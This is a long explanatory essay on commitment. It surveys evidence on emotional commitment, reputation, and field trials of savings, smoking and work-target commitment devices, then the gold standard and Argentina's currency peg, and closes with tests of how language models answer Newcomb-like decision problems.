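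According to this hypothesis, an emotion has two useful effects. It changes what you want when the time comes, so you want to follow through instead of having to carry out a plan you now regret. It also shows in your face and voice, so others can notice it and act on it. There is reasonable evidence for the first effect, since many people in the last section's experiments kept promises that nobody could enforce, and people punished more in the heat of the moment than they had planned to.

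The evidence for the second effect is weaker. The successful predictions after face-to-face conversation are what Frank would expect, but they don't show that the players were reading emotions. Manson and colleagues tested four gestures that earlier researchers had linked to untrustworthiness: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. They found no evidence that any of their groups of guessers relied on these gestures. The clips in Schniter and Shields's experiment could have shown fleeting expressions that a photograph would miss, but they didn't clearly improve predictions. However, two or three silent seconds may be too little for a fair test.

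Where faces do predict honesty, looking trustworthy may lead people to be honest, rather than the reverse. Slepian and Ames (2016) had judges rate photographs of people for trustworthiness. Two days later, the people in the photographs chose whether to tell the truth or lie to ten different partners. Those who looked trustworthy were more honest, apparently because they expected others to trust them. If so, their faces would have looked the same even if they had never become honest.

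People can also fake visible emotions. Schniter and Shields recall Richard Dawkins's example of a gene that gives its carriers both a green beard and a tendency to help others with green beards. The arrangement fails once someone grows the beard without the tendency. In the hitchhiker's terms, successful fakers raise $q$ until commitment is no longer worthwhile. Frank answered that people will examine each other more closely when cheats do more damage, which lowers $q$ again. But *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* points out that similar reasoning suggests cheats will get better at deception when cheating brings larger gains, and that either side could gain an advantage. Honest people and cheats might therefore coexist, but there is no reason to expect $p$ to be far above $q$.

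Honesty towards strangers could have evolved even if others could not detect it. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) argue that our ancestors could rarely be sure they would never meet someone again. Cheating a person who turned out to be a neighbour could mean losing decades of cooperation, a much greater loss than being kind to someone who never returned. A tendency to cooperate even in encounters that seemed to be one-offs could therefore have spread.

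These experiments all test whether people can recognise honesty or cooperation, not whether they can recognise someone whose anger would make them carry out a ruinous threat, which is the kind of commitment that matters most in Chicken.

### Reputation and repeated dealings

People who deal with each other repeatedly don't need to read faces. Suppose that after each rescue there is a probability $d$ that you will be stranded again and meet a driver who knows your record, and that drivers abandon anyone who has ever failed to pay. Paying now costs $c$ and preserves a future worth $d(V-c)/(1-d)$. It is worthwhile when

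$$c<\frac{d(V-c)}{1-d},\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{c}{V}<d.$$

A 15% chance of needing another rescue therefore justifies about the same payment as facing drivers who rescue 54% of committed travellers and 46% of others. If the chance is 90%, it is worth paying up to nine-tenths of the value of each rescue. This requires no internal commitment, since even a selfish updateful traveller would pay. Rossetti and Hilbe (2024) reviewed experiments on repeated games and found that theory describes well in which situations people cooperate, but often fails to predict which strategies they use.

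Drivers who never meet the same traveller twice can still learn from each other if someone takes the trouble to report a cheat. *Reputation Transmission without Benefit to the Reporter* (Kamei and Putterman, 2015) describes an experiment in which most people who had cooperated with a defector paid to report the defector, although they had nothing material to gain.

A record of past behaviour also helps people predict who will follow through. In Schniter and Shields's experiment, people's predictions improved once they had seen what a student and the student's partner had done in the first round. A long record of keeping promises can raise $p$ in the same way, which can make an internal commitment worth having even in a final encounter. But the record is weaker evidence if the person kept those promises to secure future help. Gauthier's farmer may have returned every favour for thirty years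 because he would need his neighbour's help again next season. Now that he is moving to Florida, his neighbour would learn more from a single promise he kept when he could have broken it undetected.

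## Field experiments on people who bind themselves

People who doubt their own resolve can use an external commitment, such as a locked account or a deposit they will lose if they fail. Economists have run randomized trials of these devices with savers, smokers, patients, workers and gym members. They usually offer the device to a random part of the group and compare everyone who got the offer, including those who turned it down, with those who got no offer. Comparing users with everyone else would be misleading, because people who sign a contract to quit smoking, for example, are probably already keener to quit.

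### Locked savings accounts

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) tested a savings account that a rural bank in the Philippines offered to 710 existing or former clients. Clients chose a date or a target amount and could withdraw nothing until they reached it. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one and differed only in restricting withdrawals. Even so, 202 people (28%) opened one.

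After a year, savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more per person in the group assigned to receive the offer than in a control group. This was equal to about four-fifths of the offer group's average balance before the trial. The estimate is imprecise, and some of the gain may have come from the bank's encouragement to save. Compared with a third group, which got a visit encouraging them to save but no offer of the account, the gain was 288 pesos, which could easily be due to chance. The share of people whose balances grew is better evidence that the account worked. The offer raised it by 10 percentage points compared with the control group and by about 6 points compared with the encouragement-only group.

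Half of those who opened an account never added to the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Of the 62 who chose an amount as their goal, only six reached it within the year. But few people seem to have regretted the restriction. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached their chosen date, and all but one of the owners left the money in, although some may have done so because the sum was too small to bother collecting.

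### Savers who set their own penalties

The locked account stopped people from withdrawing money but didn't make them deposit any. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, compared it with a stricter account at another Philippine bank. The 913 participants lived in low- and middle-income areas and expected a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs. Marketers helped them make a three- to six-month savings plan for it and offered everyone an ordinary account. They then offered half an account that made the planned instalments binding, and offered a quarter the same kind of locked account that Ashraf and colleagues had tested.

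Savers who fell three instalments behind on the stricter account had to pay a penalty to charity. They chose the amount when they signed, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos.

| | Instalment account | Locked account |
|---|---|---|
| Share who took it up | 27% | 42% |
| Extra savings at the bank per person offered it | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Share of users who followed through | 45% completed their plan | 21% made any deposit after the first |
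| Cost of failing | Usually 150 to 300 pesos | Savings stay locked |

The instalment account produced almost three times as much extra saving, after subtracting the penalties. Yet 55% of its users defaulted and lost about a day's wages. More than half of the defaults came right after the account opened, and most other users completed their plans. If bad luck had been the main cause, more people would have dropped out partway through. John thinks many savers had chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour.

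An example illustrates John's model of this mistake. Suppose you earn $100 a month and want to buy something next month that costs $160 and is worth $180 to you. You have to save $60 this month. Next month you will then have something worth $180 instead of $100 of ordinary spending, a gain of $80. If you give that gain only 60% of its value when the time comes to save, it feels like $48, so you won't save unless failing costs you at least $12. But if you expect to give it 70% of its value, or $56, you will think a $4 penalty is enough. You sign up for that penalty, fail to save and lose the $4.

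The people harmed are those who know they have a problem but underestimate it. Someone who knew the true figure would choose the $12 penalty, save, and end up $20 better off, while someone who saw no problem would not sign and would lose nothing.

Some of John's evidence fits this account. About 80% of users chose the smallest penalty allowed. John also tried to identify people who were impatient and knew it, by asking how they would trade money now against money later and how tempted they would be to use up restaurant vouchers too soon. These people were less likely to sign, but those who did chose larger penalties and defaulted less. However, only about one participant in six showed the relevant kind of impatience, so this part of the evidence comes from few people.

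### Deposits that smokers and patients could lose

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered a contract to 781 smokers on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Smokers who signed paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed or missed the test forfeited it to charity.

Only 83 people (11%) signed. They deposited about 550 pesos on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. Before the offer, 74% of them had said they would quit within six months, but only 34% passed the test. Those who failed lost 277 pesos on average. Those who passed had deposited almost four times as much, but this doesn't show that larger deposits helped them quit, since people who were managing to quit had less reason to stop depositing.

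A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test. Smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on how the researchers treated people they hadn't tested. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed. The bank had returned or forfeited the deposits six months earlier, so nobody still had money at risk. Giné and colleagues suggest that a temporary commitment can help people form a lasting habit.

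The contracts alone may not explain this effect, though. In the largest wave of the trial, 515 smokers were offered the contract and 49 signed. If everyone without a test result was still smoking, 11.5% of those offered the contract had quit after a year, against 8.5% of the control group. That is about 15 extra people, but only nine of those who signed passed the test. Either the measured effect is too large by chance, or the offer also helped some people who refused it. Giné and colleagues acknowledge that just knowing about the contract might have prompted people to try to quit.

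Prepaid medical visits had no such success. J-PAL's *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health in India* describes a trial with 1,725 adults in rural Punjab who had high blood pressure or were at risk of it. *Self-Control and Chronic Illness* (Bai, 2023) explains that the aim was for them to visit a village clinic three times in six months. The researchers offered some patients commitment contracts and others discount coupons. A patient who pays for a visit in advance gives up the money whether or not they go, so going should be more attractive when the day comes.

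According to John's review of the trial, about 14% of patients took up the contracts that had no added benefits, and 66% of those people didn't attend a single visit they had paid for, losing 90 to 135 rupees. More patients accepted some of the other contracts, but *Self-Control and Demand for Preventive Health* reports no effect on doctor visits. Bai, Handel and colleagues (2017) offer an explanation similar to John's, that many patients knew they needed some commitment but were too optimistic about how well a weak one would work.

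### Workers who chose a harsher contract

Workers at a data entry firm in India were much better at choosing commitments they could keep. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) studied 102 workers over eight months. The firm normally paid 0.03 rupees for each item entered correctly. On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target, and if they missed it, they got half the usual rate for everything they had done. With a target of 4,000 items, a worker who entered 5,000 would still earn 150 rupees, but one who entered 3,900 would earn 58.50 rupees instead of 117.

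A target could therefore only reduce a worker's pay for a given amount of work. Workers still chose a target 36% of the time. Having the choice raised output by 2% on average, which implies an increase of about 6% on days when workers set a target. They missed their targets 2.6% of the time. Kaur and colleagues estimate that without the threat of lower pay, workers would have missed the same targets about 9% of the time.

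Letting workers choose their own targets mattered, as well as the penalty. When the researchers imposed targets, workers missed them between 9% and 14% of the time. The two higher targets raised output, but workers lost so much pay when they fell short that their earnings didn't clearly rise.

These workers had several advantages over John's savers. They had tried the penalty contract during training, they could choose again every few days, and a mistake cost them at most half a day's pay. They also had time to learn. Everyone tended to work harder as payday approached, but some increased their effort much more than others, which suggests that delayed rewards motivated them less. Many workers experimented with targets at first, but after two months, those whose effort rose most before payday were 20 percentage points more likely than the others to choose one. A saver with a six-month plan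 or a smoker making one attempt to quit gets far less practice.

### Self-knowledge or confusion

Take-up rates of 11% to 42% could mean that a substantial minority of people understand their weaknesses and want protection from them, or that people make mistakes when they evaluate unfamiliar contracts. Suppose a contract would leave everyone $5 worse off, but people misjudge its value by up to $10 in either direction, with every error equally likely. A quarter of them would still accept it.

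In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) tested for such mistakes by offering gym members contracts that committed them to more visits and contracts that committed them to fewer. Someone who keeps putting off exercise has reason to want the first kind but not the second. Yet about half of those who accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer, according to an earlier version of the paper.

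The trial had 1,248 participants, and the contracts for more visits led people to exercise more. But people were hardly more likely to sign if they were more inconsistent over time or believed they were. Carrera and colleagues concluded that errors in valuing the contracts and incorrect beliefs both affected take-up. Giving people information that made them more aware of their inconsistency reduced their demand for commitment. This fits John's finding that more self-aware savers were less willing to sign, perhaps because they could see the penalty was too weak for them.

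The earlier savings trial was more encouraging, at least for women. Some women preferred a smaller sum now to a larger one in a month, but would wait the extra month if both payments were far off. These women were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open a locked account. For men, the difference was 5 points and could have been due to chance. The Indian workers provide better evidence of self-knowledge, because their choices came to match their payday effects as they gained experience. When people see an offer only once, their choice may reflect a first guess more than their considered wishes.

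### Why demand is usually low

Most people in these trials turned the commitment devices down, and there is little demand for similar ones outside trials. In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, Laibson (2015) tries to explain this with a model of people who put off a task. Demand in the model depends on how much the value of a person's time varies, how much they lose by delaying, how well they understand their tendency to procrastinate, and what the commitment costs.

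For example, suppose your pension paperwork takes an afternoon. An afternoon is worth $20 to you on a quiet day and $100 on a busy one, and half of all days are busy. If you commit now to doing the paperwork on Tuesday, it will cost you $60 on average, because Tuesday may be busy. If you stay flexible, you can wait for a quiet day, when it will cost you only $20, plus $5 for each day of delay. Committing is then worthwhile only if you would otherwise delay for more than eight days.

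Each of Laibson's factors changes this calculation. If every afternoon were worth $60, you would lose nothing by fixing the day, so commitment would save you money however short the delay. If delay cost $20 a day, commitment would be worthwhile once you expected to wait more than two days. A $10 fee for the commitment would raise the break-even delay from eight days to ten. If you expected to delay for three days but would actually delay for a month, you would turn down a commitment that would have saved you money.

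Laibson's *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?* treats demand for commitment as a special case because, in its calibrated model, the disadvantages of commitment often outweigh the benefits people expect from it. Low take-up therefore doesn't show that most people carry out their plans easily. They may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that binding themselves would be worse for them than lapsing.

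Uncertainty can especially discourage people with the worst self-control from committing. Suppose the saver in John's model has a 30% chance each month of losing that month's income. If they value next month's gain at only 30% of its worth, it takes a penalty of about $38 to make them save. They will have to pay it 30% of the time through no fault of their own, at an average cost of about $11. The plan's $20 benefit is worth just under $10 on average, because they have only a 49% chance of keeping their income in both months, so they are right to refuse. If they instead value the gain at 60% of its worth, the necessary penalty falls to about $16, and the commitment is worth making.

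### What failed commitments cost

Many people fail to keep commitments they chose and sometimes paid for. John's review covers several other devices tested in trials or sold commercially.

| Device | Users who followed through | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to put a future tax refund into a locked account | 43% | $75 |
| Bet on one's own weight loss | 20% | $143 on average |
| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 63% | $58 on average |
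| Daily payment available only after passing an alcohol test | 63% | 30 to 60 rupees a day |

A failed commitment isn't always harmful. Some of the smokers who lost their deposits said they had spent less on cigarettes, and a serious attempt to quit may make a later one more likely to succeed. The harm is clearer among John's savers, because most of those who defaulted stopped paying almost at once and so gained little to offset the penalty. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization whose Philippine office worked with John, puts their loss at one to two days' wages. It accepts that a programme can look successful on average even though most people who join it lose money.

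Lost flexibility is harder to measure than penalties. In John's trial, 45% of people with locked accounts had chosen an amount as their goal. If they stopped saving, they couldn't get their deposits back, and after two years the bank would start deducting fees for inactive accounts. A deadline can also do harm by ruling out late work. In an experiment by Bisin and Hyndman that John's review includes, 37% of people who could set their own binding deadlines for three tasks finished on time, compared with 47% of a control group.

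Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering their gym contracts left people worse off on balance, even though the contracts increased exercise. Paying people a little for each visit could have produced the same average increase more efficiently. People who misjudge how they will behave later can still collect these payments, and those with a good reason to stay home lose only that day's payment.

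### Changed tastes and new information

A smoker who relapses in the third month usually has a stronger desire to smoke but no new information about cigarettes. The deposit guards against this change in desire, which updateless decision theory does not address.

Savers may also have been protecting their money from other people. A woman with a locked account can truthfully tell her relatives that she has nothing to lend them, much as Schelling's union negotiators could truthfully say they could not settle for less. Ashraf and colleagues doubted that wives were mainly hiding money from their husbands, since single women were at least as likely as married women to open an account. But most single women in the area lived with their extended families, who might have asked for money too.

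Both savings trials deliberately left people free to respond to new information. Clients could withdraw their money early after a medical emergency or a death in the family, or if they moved away. But a bank can make exceptions only for events it can verify, and a client with some other good reason to withdraw early could not have done so.

The Indian workers had no such exceptions. If the computer network slowed down, they could miss a target through no fault of their own and lose half their pay. Kaur and colleagues had expected more demand for targets on the evening before work than on the morning itself, because people tend to be more ambitious about work that is further away. But demand was about the same at both times. A likely reason is that workers knew more about the day's conditions by morning and valued having that information before they committed themselves. This would explain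 why the expected difference did appear when there was less uncertainty about output.

An updateless worker would value it too. A slow network changes how much the worker can produce today, and nobody pays them for what they would have done on a fast day. A closer test would involve two farmers who agree before the harvest that whoever does better will compensate the other. Both want this insurance at the time, but after the harvest the luckier farmer has to pay for protection that turned out to be unnecessary. If they will never deal with each other again and no court will enforce the agreement, the farmer who pays gives up money for the same reason as an agent who pays Omega.

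## Countries that held to a monetary commitment

People who broke the commitments in the last section usually lost at most a few weeks' wages. A government's promise about its currency can last for decades and affect everyone who uses the money. Two such promises, the gold standard and Argentina's fixed exchange rate, brought large benefits at first and did great damage later.

### The promise to pay in gold

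Under the gold standard, a government fixed the price of gold in its own currency and promised to exchange notes for gold at that price. In the United States, the price was $20.67 an ounce from 1837 to 1933, apart from an interruption during and after the Civil War. The promise limited how much money a government could print, because anyone who lost confidence in the notes could ask for gold instead.

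Governments accepted this limit partly because they wanted to borrow. Once lenders have bought its bonds, a government is tempted to print money and repay them in currency that is worth less, much as Kydland and Prescott's government is tempted to build the levee. If lenders want a return of 3% in gold but see a 10% chance that the currency will lose half its value before they are repaid, they will demand about 8.4% interest. Lenders will charge this rate even to a government that fully intends to pay if they don't believe it.

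Bordo and Rockoff (1995), in *The Gold Standard as a 'Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval'*, compared nine countries that borrowed from western Europe between 1870 and 1914. Those that stayed on gold throughout paid lower interest than those that went on and off it, even on bonds that promised repayment in gold. Since such bonds already protected lenders from inflation, lenders seem to have taken a country's commitment to gold as a sign of careful government. Obstfeld and Taylor (2002), in *Sovereign Risk, Credibility and the Gold Standard*, estimated the saving at 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points, or £40,000 to £60,000 a year on a debt of £10 million.

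Niall Ferguson and Moritz Schularick dispute that being on the gold standard made borrowing cheaper for poor countries. They examined sixty borrowers in London and concluded that investors looked behind "the thin film of gold" when lending to poor countries, according to a summary of their paper in Marginal Revolution's *The credibility of the gold standard* (2012). A government with sound finances finds it easier both to stay on gold and to borrow cheaply, so a simple comparison of countries on and off gold may attribute lower borrowing costs to the commitment when they were due to sound finances.

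Italy's record suggests that lenders responded both to a formal commitment to gold and to policies consistent with one. Bordo and Kydland (1992) report in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* that Italy paid over 2 percentage points more than France to borrow while it was off gold from 1866 to 1883, and almost nothing extra while it was on gold during the next decade. After Italy left gold again in 1894, the gap returned to about 2 points. It fell to half a point after 1902, although Italy did not return to gold before the First World War. By then, Italy's budget was often in surplus and its exchange rate with France was close to the old level.

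### An exception for wars

Bordo and Kydland argue that the promise contained an exception that everyone understood. In a major war, a government could stop paying out gold and print money, as long as it resumed payment at the old price after the war and a period of adjustment. The rule is a policy with one action for peace and another for war, so a government that suspends payment in wartime is still following it.

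An exception does not have to weaken a promise. Lenders would not believe a government that promised to pay out gold even during an invasion, and if it broke that promise, they would trust it less just when it most needed loans. An exception prevents this if lenders can see for themselves whether it applies.

For example, suppose lenders think their government is equally likely to be honest or opportunistic. An honest government suspends payment only in emergencies, which occur in one decade out of ten. An opportunistic one also suspends in every emergency, but it finds other excuses too, so it suspends in five decades out of ten. If the emergency is a war, everyone can see it, and lenders learn nothing new about the government's honesty from a suspension. If lenders can't check whether there is an emergency, a suspension lowers their estimate of the probability that the government is honest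 from one half to one sixth.

This is why Bordo and Kydland think a practical rule should have few exceptions. A rule with more exceptions would suit more situations, but the public would find it harder to tell whether the government was keeping its word. Some countries also made the rule hard to change. In Sweden, parliament had to pass the same change twice, with an election in between.

Britain used the wartime exception in 1797, when people were rushing to withdraw gold and a French invasion threatened. The government expected the suspension to last for months, but it lasted until 1821, six years after the war ended. Bordo and Kydland regard the repeated postponements after 1815 as departures from the rule. Britain still returned to the old gold price, despite opposition from farmers and manufacturers, who were hurt by the falling prices this required. Bordo and Kydland suggest that this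 record helped Britain finance the First World War with borrowing and paper money.

Resuming payment after a war is like paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. The lenders have already provided the money because they expected the government to honour its debts in full.

### Leaving gold in the 1930s

Most countries that had suspended payment during the First World War returned to gold in the 1920s. Bernanke and James (1991), in *The Gold Standard, Deflation, and Financial Crisis in the Great Depression*, explain why the restored system spread falling prices from country to country. A country that lost gold had to reduce its money supply. If its central bank had to hold gold worth 40% of the money it issued, losing $1 of gold meant cutting the money supply by $2.50. But a country that gained gold did not have to expand its money supply. France's share of the gold held by 24 countries rose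 from 15% in 1928 to 32% in 1932, and French prices fell anyway. Wholesale prices in countries on gold fell by about 13% in 1930 and again in 1931, which made debts harder to repay and helped cause bank failures.

A country could escape by devaluing, or lowering the value of its currency in gold. The table shows industrial output as a percentage of its 1929 level, calculated from Bernanke and James's annual growth rates.

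| Country | Devalued | Output in 1932 | Output in 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 1931 | 84% | 105% |
| Sweden | September 1931 | 89% | 122% |
| Canada | September 1931 | 58% | 82% |
| United States | April 1933 | 54% | 76% |
| Belgium | March 1935 | 69% | 82% |
| Netherlands | October 1936 | 84% | 90% |
| France | October 1936 | 71% | 72% |

Britain and the Netherlands had lost the same share of their output by 1932, but by 1935 Britain had passed its 1929 level while the Netherlands was still 10% below its own. Across all 24 countries, output between 1932 and 1935 grew about seven percentage points a year faster in countries off the gold standard than in those still on it.

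Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, found the same pattern in ten European countries. On average, countries whose currencies had lost 10% more of their gold value by 1935 had industrial output about 7 points higher (1929 = 100). Devaluation made exports cheaper, lowered wages relative to prices, and allowed central banks to cut interest rates.

Countries chose when to leave the gold standard, so those that left early might have recovered quickly anyway. Eichengreen and Sachs reply that devaluation came before recovery in every case, and that the choice depended heavily on what had happened in the 1920s. French people remembered the inflation of those years and would not consider devaluing until 1936, while Britain had avoided such inflation and gave up gold with little regret. This reply strengthens the case that devaluation caused recovery,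 but a country's history could also have affected its recovery in other ways.

Bouscasse also points out that the comparison doesn't show whether Britain did better than France because devaluation helped Britain or because it hurt France. Eichengreen and Sachs themselves concluded that individual devaluations harmed neighbouring countries, though they thought a coordinated one would have helped everyone. More recent work supports the view that devaluation helped the countries that did it. *Devaluation, Exports, and Recovery from the Great Depression* cites a 2024 analysis by Bouscasse that found more than a correlation, and describes the boost to Britain's export industries as "an initial spark" for its recovery.

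### Whether the return to gold was a mistake from the start

The gold standard had worked for more than thirty years before 1914 without a major crisis, so governments had some reason to expect it to work again. But some of the dangers were known. Officials at a 1922 conference in Genoa worried that there was too little gold to prevent prices from falling. They recommended that central banks also hold pounds and dollars as reserves, but this created a new weakness, because central banks rushed to sell these currencies when they feared devaluation. In 1925, John Maynard Keynes warned that Britain's return to gold at the pre-war price would overvalue the pound.

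Historians disagree about which mistake mattered most. Bernanke and James recount that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the American central bank for failing to protect the money supply, while Peter Temin replied that its commitment to gold left it little choice. Bernanke and James consider the first contractions in France and the United States largely self-inflicted. A Cato Institute essay instead blames Europe's wartime departure from gold and its bungled return to it.

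Economists disagree about whether returning to gold lowered countries' borrowing costs. Bordo and Edelstein (1999), in *Was Adherence to the Gold Standard a "Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval"?*, found that American lenders charged countries substantially less once they were back on gold. Obstfeld and Taylor, who studied the London market, found that returning at the old price was not enough to lower these costs.

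The policy of the 1920s therefore looks flawed by the standards of its own time, though few people foresaw how much damage it would do. The old exception didn't help because it covered wars, not depressions. Bordo and Kydland count Roosevelt's devaluation in 1933 as a clear breach of the rule. An exception for deep depressions would have allowed the devaluation, but governments could have stretched it to cover milder depressions.

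### Argentina's fixed exchange rate

In early 1991, prices in Argentina were rising by 27% a month, fast enough to multiply almost 18-fold in a year. That April, a new law fixed the currency to the US dollar, at what became one peso per dollar, and required the central bank to back the money it issued with foreign reserves, though it could count some of the Argentine government's dollar bonds toward them. According to the International Monetary Fund Independent Evaluation Office's *Report on the Evaluation of the Role of the IMF in Argentina* (2004), monthly inflation had fallen to 2.8% by May. Annual inflation was 84% in 1991 and 3.9% in 1994, and prices were falling slightly by the end of the decade. The economy grew by an average of nearly 6% a year from 1991 to 1998.

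The government wanted people to believe that it could not turn back. De la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler (2003), in *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs*, compare the plan to the story of Hernán Cortés burning his ships so that his crew could not retreat. Besides passing the law, the government made leaving more expensive in several ways:

- It borrowed in dollars, partly because borrowing in pesos would have suggested that it expected a devaluation.
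- It let privatised utilities set their prices in dollars.
- It avoided rules that would have discouraged banks from lending dollars to people and firms that earned pesos.

The last of these was especially dangerous. Suppose a family earning 20,000 pesos a year owes $50,000 on its home. The debt equals two and a half years' income at one peso per dollar, but eight and a half at 3.4 pesos per dollar, the rate at the end of 2002. If many families and firms are in this position, a devaluation can bankrupt them and then their banks.

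De la Torre and colleagues argue that these costs strengthened confidence in the exchange rate in calm times but made people more anxious when the rate came under pressure. People who fear that a devaluation will ruin the banks have a reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of one, and their withdrawals may cause the devaluation.

Argentina's fixed exchange rate came under pressure after 1998. The peso rose with the dollar against other currencies, Brazil devalued in January 1999, and foreign lenders withdrew. Argentina could not devalue, so its wages and prices had to fall instead, which they did slowly. Between December 2000 and November 2001, 47 of the 50 largest banks lost deposits. In December 2001, the government limited cash withdrawals and, after riots, defaulted on its debt. It gave up the fixed rate in January 2002.

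Argentina's output shrank by 3.4% in 1999, 0.8% in 2000, 4.4% in 2001 and 10.9% in 2002, a total fall of about 18%. Unemployment rose from about 13% in 1998 to over 20%, and inflation returned, reaching 41% in 2002. The government converted dollar loans into pesos at the old rate but bank deposits at 1.4 pesos per dollar. This protected many borrowers at the expense of depositors and banks.

### Whether Argentina could have planned its exit

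De la Torre and colleagues say that the dollar was always a poor match for Argentina's economy, because Argentina faced different shocks from the United States and much of its trade was with countries whose currencies moved against the dollar. The government accepted this because stopping inflation was more urgent. The Evaluation Office puts more blame on later governments, which let debt build up when the fixed rate required especially careful budgets. De la Torre and colleagues reply, in effect, that the fixed rate failed to produce the budget discipline it was supposed to produce.

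Both accounts are compatible with the view that it was sensible to fix the rate in 1991 but not to keep it fixed indefinitely. Nobody could have predicted the date of Brazil's devaluation, but a rise in the dollar was an ordinary risk that anyone could imagine, so this was not a case of awareness growth. The law's drafters had planned an exit in case the peso became strong enough for the central bank to let it rise above one dollar, but they had no plan for a peso that needed to fall.

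The Evaluation Office recommends that the IMF adopt "stop-loss rules", criteria set at the start of a crisis for deciding when a strategy has failed. A government would find it harder to announce such a rule for its own currency. If everyone knew that Argentina would devalue once its reserves fell below $10 billion, people would rush to exchange their pesos when reserves reached $11 billion, and so trigger the devaluation. IMF staff avoided even discussing the exchange rate with the government, partly because they feared that a leak would start a run. The gold standard's exception for war didn't have this problem, because savers couldn't trigger it by withdrawing their money.

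No country closely comparable to Argentina left a similar arrangement a few years earlier, so estimates of what an earlier exit would have cost rely more on economic reasoning than on comparison. De la Torre and colleagues think the government could have avoided a general banking collapse by keeping existing contracts in dollars and using a new currency for everyday payments, though they accept that some banks would have failed anyway.

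### Why a government is not a single agent

An updateless agent that pays Omega accepts a loss in one situation for a gain in another, and judges both by the same values. When a government keeps a promise about its currency, the gains and losses often go to different people. If it returns to gold at the old price, bondholders benefit, while farmers with debts suffer from falling prices. The decision may then depend on which group has more power. The law that restored gold payments after the Civil War passed the US Congress by a majority of one.

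The people in charge also change, and even those who return may not keep to their earlier plans. Domingo Cavallo was Argentina's economy minister when the fixed rate began and again in 2001. In his second term, he subsidised exports and taxed imports, which amounted to a devaluation for trade. He also removed the limits on the central bank's power to create money. These steps increased doubts about the fixed rate he was trying to save.

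Governments also have ordinary reasons to keep their promises. In 1821, Britain could expect to need loans for another war, so even an updateful government might have accepted falling prices to protect its credit. To test whether a government would keep its promise only because that had been the best policy, we would need one that never expected to borrow again.

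## Tests of language models on commitment problems

A government faces each crisis only once, so nobody can observe what it would have done if events had gone differently. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are easier to study because a researcher can put the same problem to a model hundreds of times, or have copies of it play against each other. So far, researchers have learned much more about how models handle Newcomb's problem than about whether they would keep to a policy after an unwelcome observation.

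### A benchmark of Newcomb-like problems

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper, Miles Kodama, Chi Nguyen and Ethan Perez published a set of multiple-choice questions, now called DTBench, about situations like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice is evidence of what a predictor or a copy of the agent does. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the set has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and 130 about attitudes. For example, the question of what a follower of CDT would do in Newcomb's problem has a correct answer whatever you think of CDT, while the question of whether you should take one box is about attitudes.

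In the 2024 paper, models that did better on the questions with correct answers were also more likely to take one box, as EDT recommends. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* summarises this result and adds that models that did better on general tests of ability were also more likely to one-box. Better reasoning might lead to one-boxing. Alternatively, more capable models may have learned more from online writing about decision theory, or learned to give answers that human raters find thoughtful.

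Models have since become very good at working out what each theory recommends. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98% on the questions that have correct answers, where random guessing would score 40%. This result doesn't show what a model would itself choose, which is harder to establish.

### How recent models answer

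In 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported that every model tested took one box, though none mentioned FDT or updateless theory. In an informal test in early 2026, described in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, seven newer models also took one box. Only two of them, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, said they would switch to taking both boxes if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1 million.

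If the predictor is right 99% of the time, switching to both boxes is correct under both CDT and EDT. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,001, or about $991, and taking both is worth $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001, or about $1,010. An updateless agent would switch too, since it has nothing to observe before choosing. One-boxing is better from the prior only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Some models may have assumed a perfect predictor, but Grok 4 calculated roughly the same two values as DeepSeek and still took one box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* treats this as the more principled response. It looks more like attachment to a familiar answer, because no theory discussed so far recommends the lower-value option here.

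*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that two later models, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. This is weak evidence of how they would act. A reader of the 2025 test noticed that some models called the predictor "Omega", as people on LessWrong do, so the models may be repeating the views of that community, which has written a great deal about these problems.

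### Why the benchmark can't identify updateless agents

Anthropic ran the benchmark on its own models and found that their agreement with EDT rose almost linearly with their score on the questions with correct answers. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4.7 model, suggests the models are really moving towards something the benchmark can't measure, and hints that this is FDT. A member of the benchmark's team replied in the comments that EDT and FDT agree on almost all the questions, so the trend fits both equally well.

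A few questions do separate updateless from updateful choice, including counterfactual mugging, Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail. In a typical version of XOR blackmail, you fear that your house has termites, which would cost you $1 million. Someone who knows whether it does, and can predict you perfectly, may send you a letter asking for $1,000. They send it only if either the house has termites or you would pay on receiving the letter, but not both.

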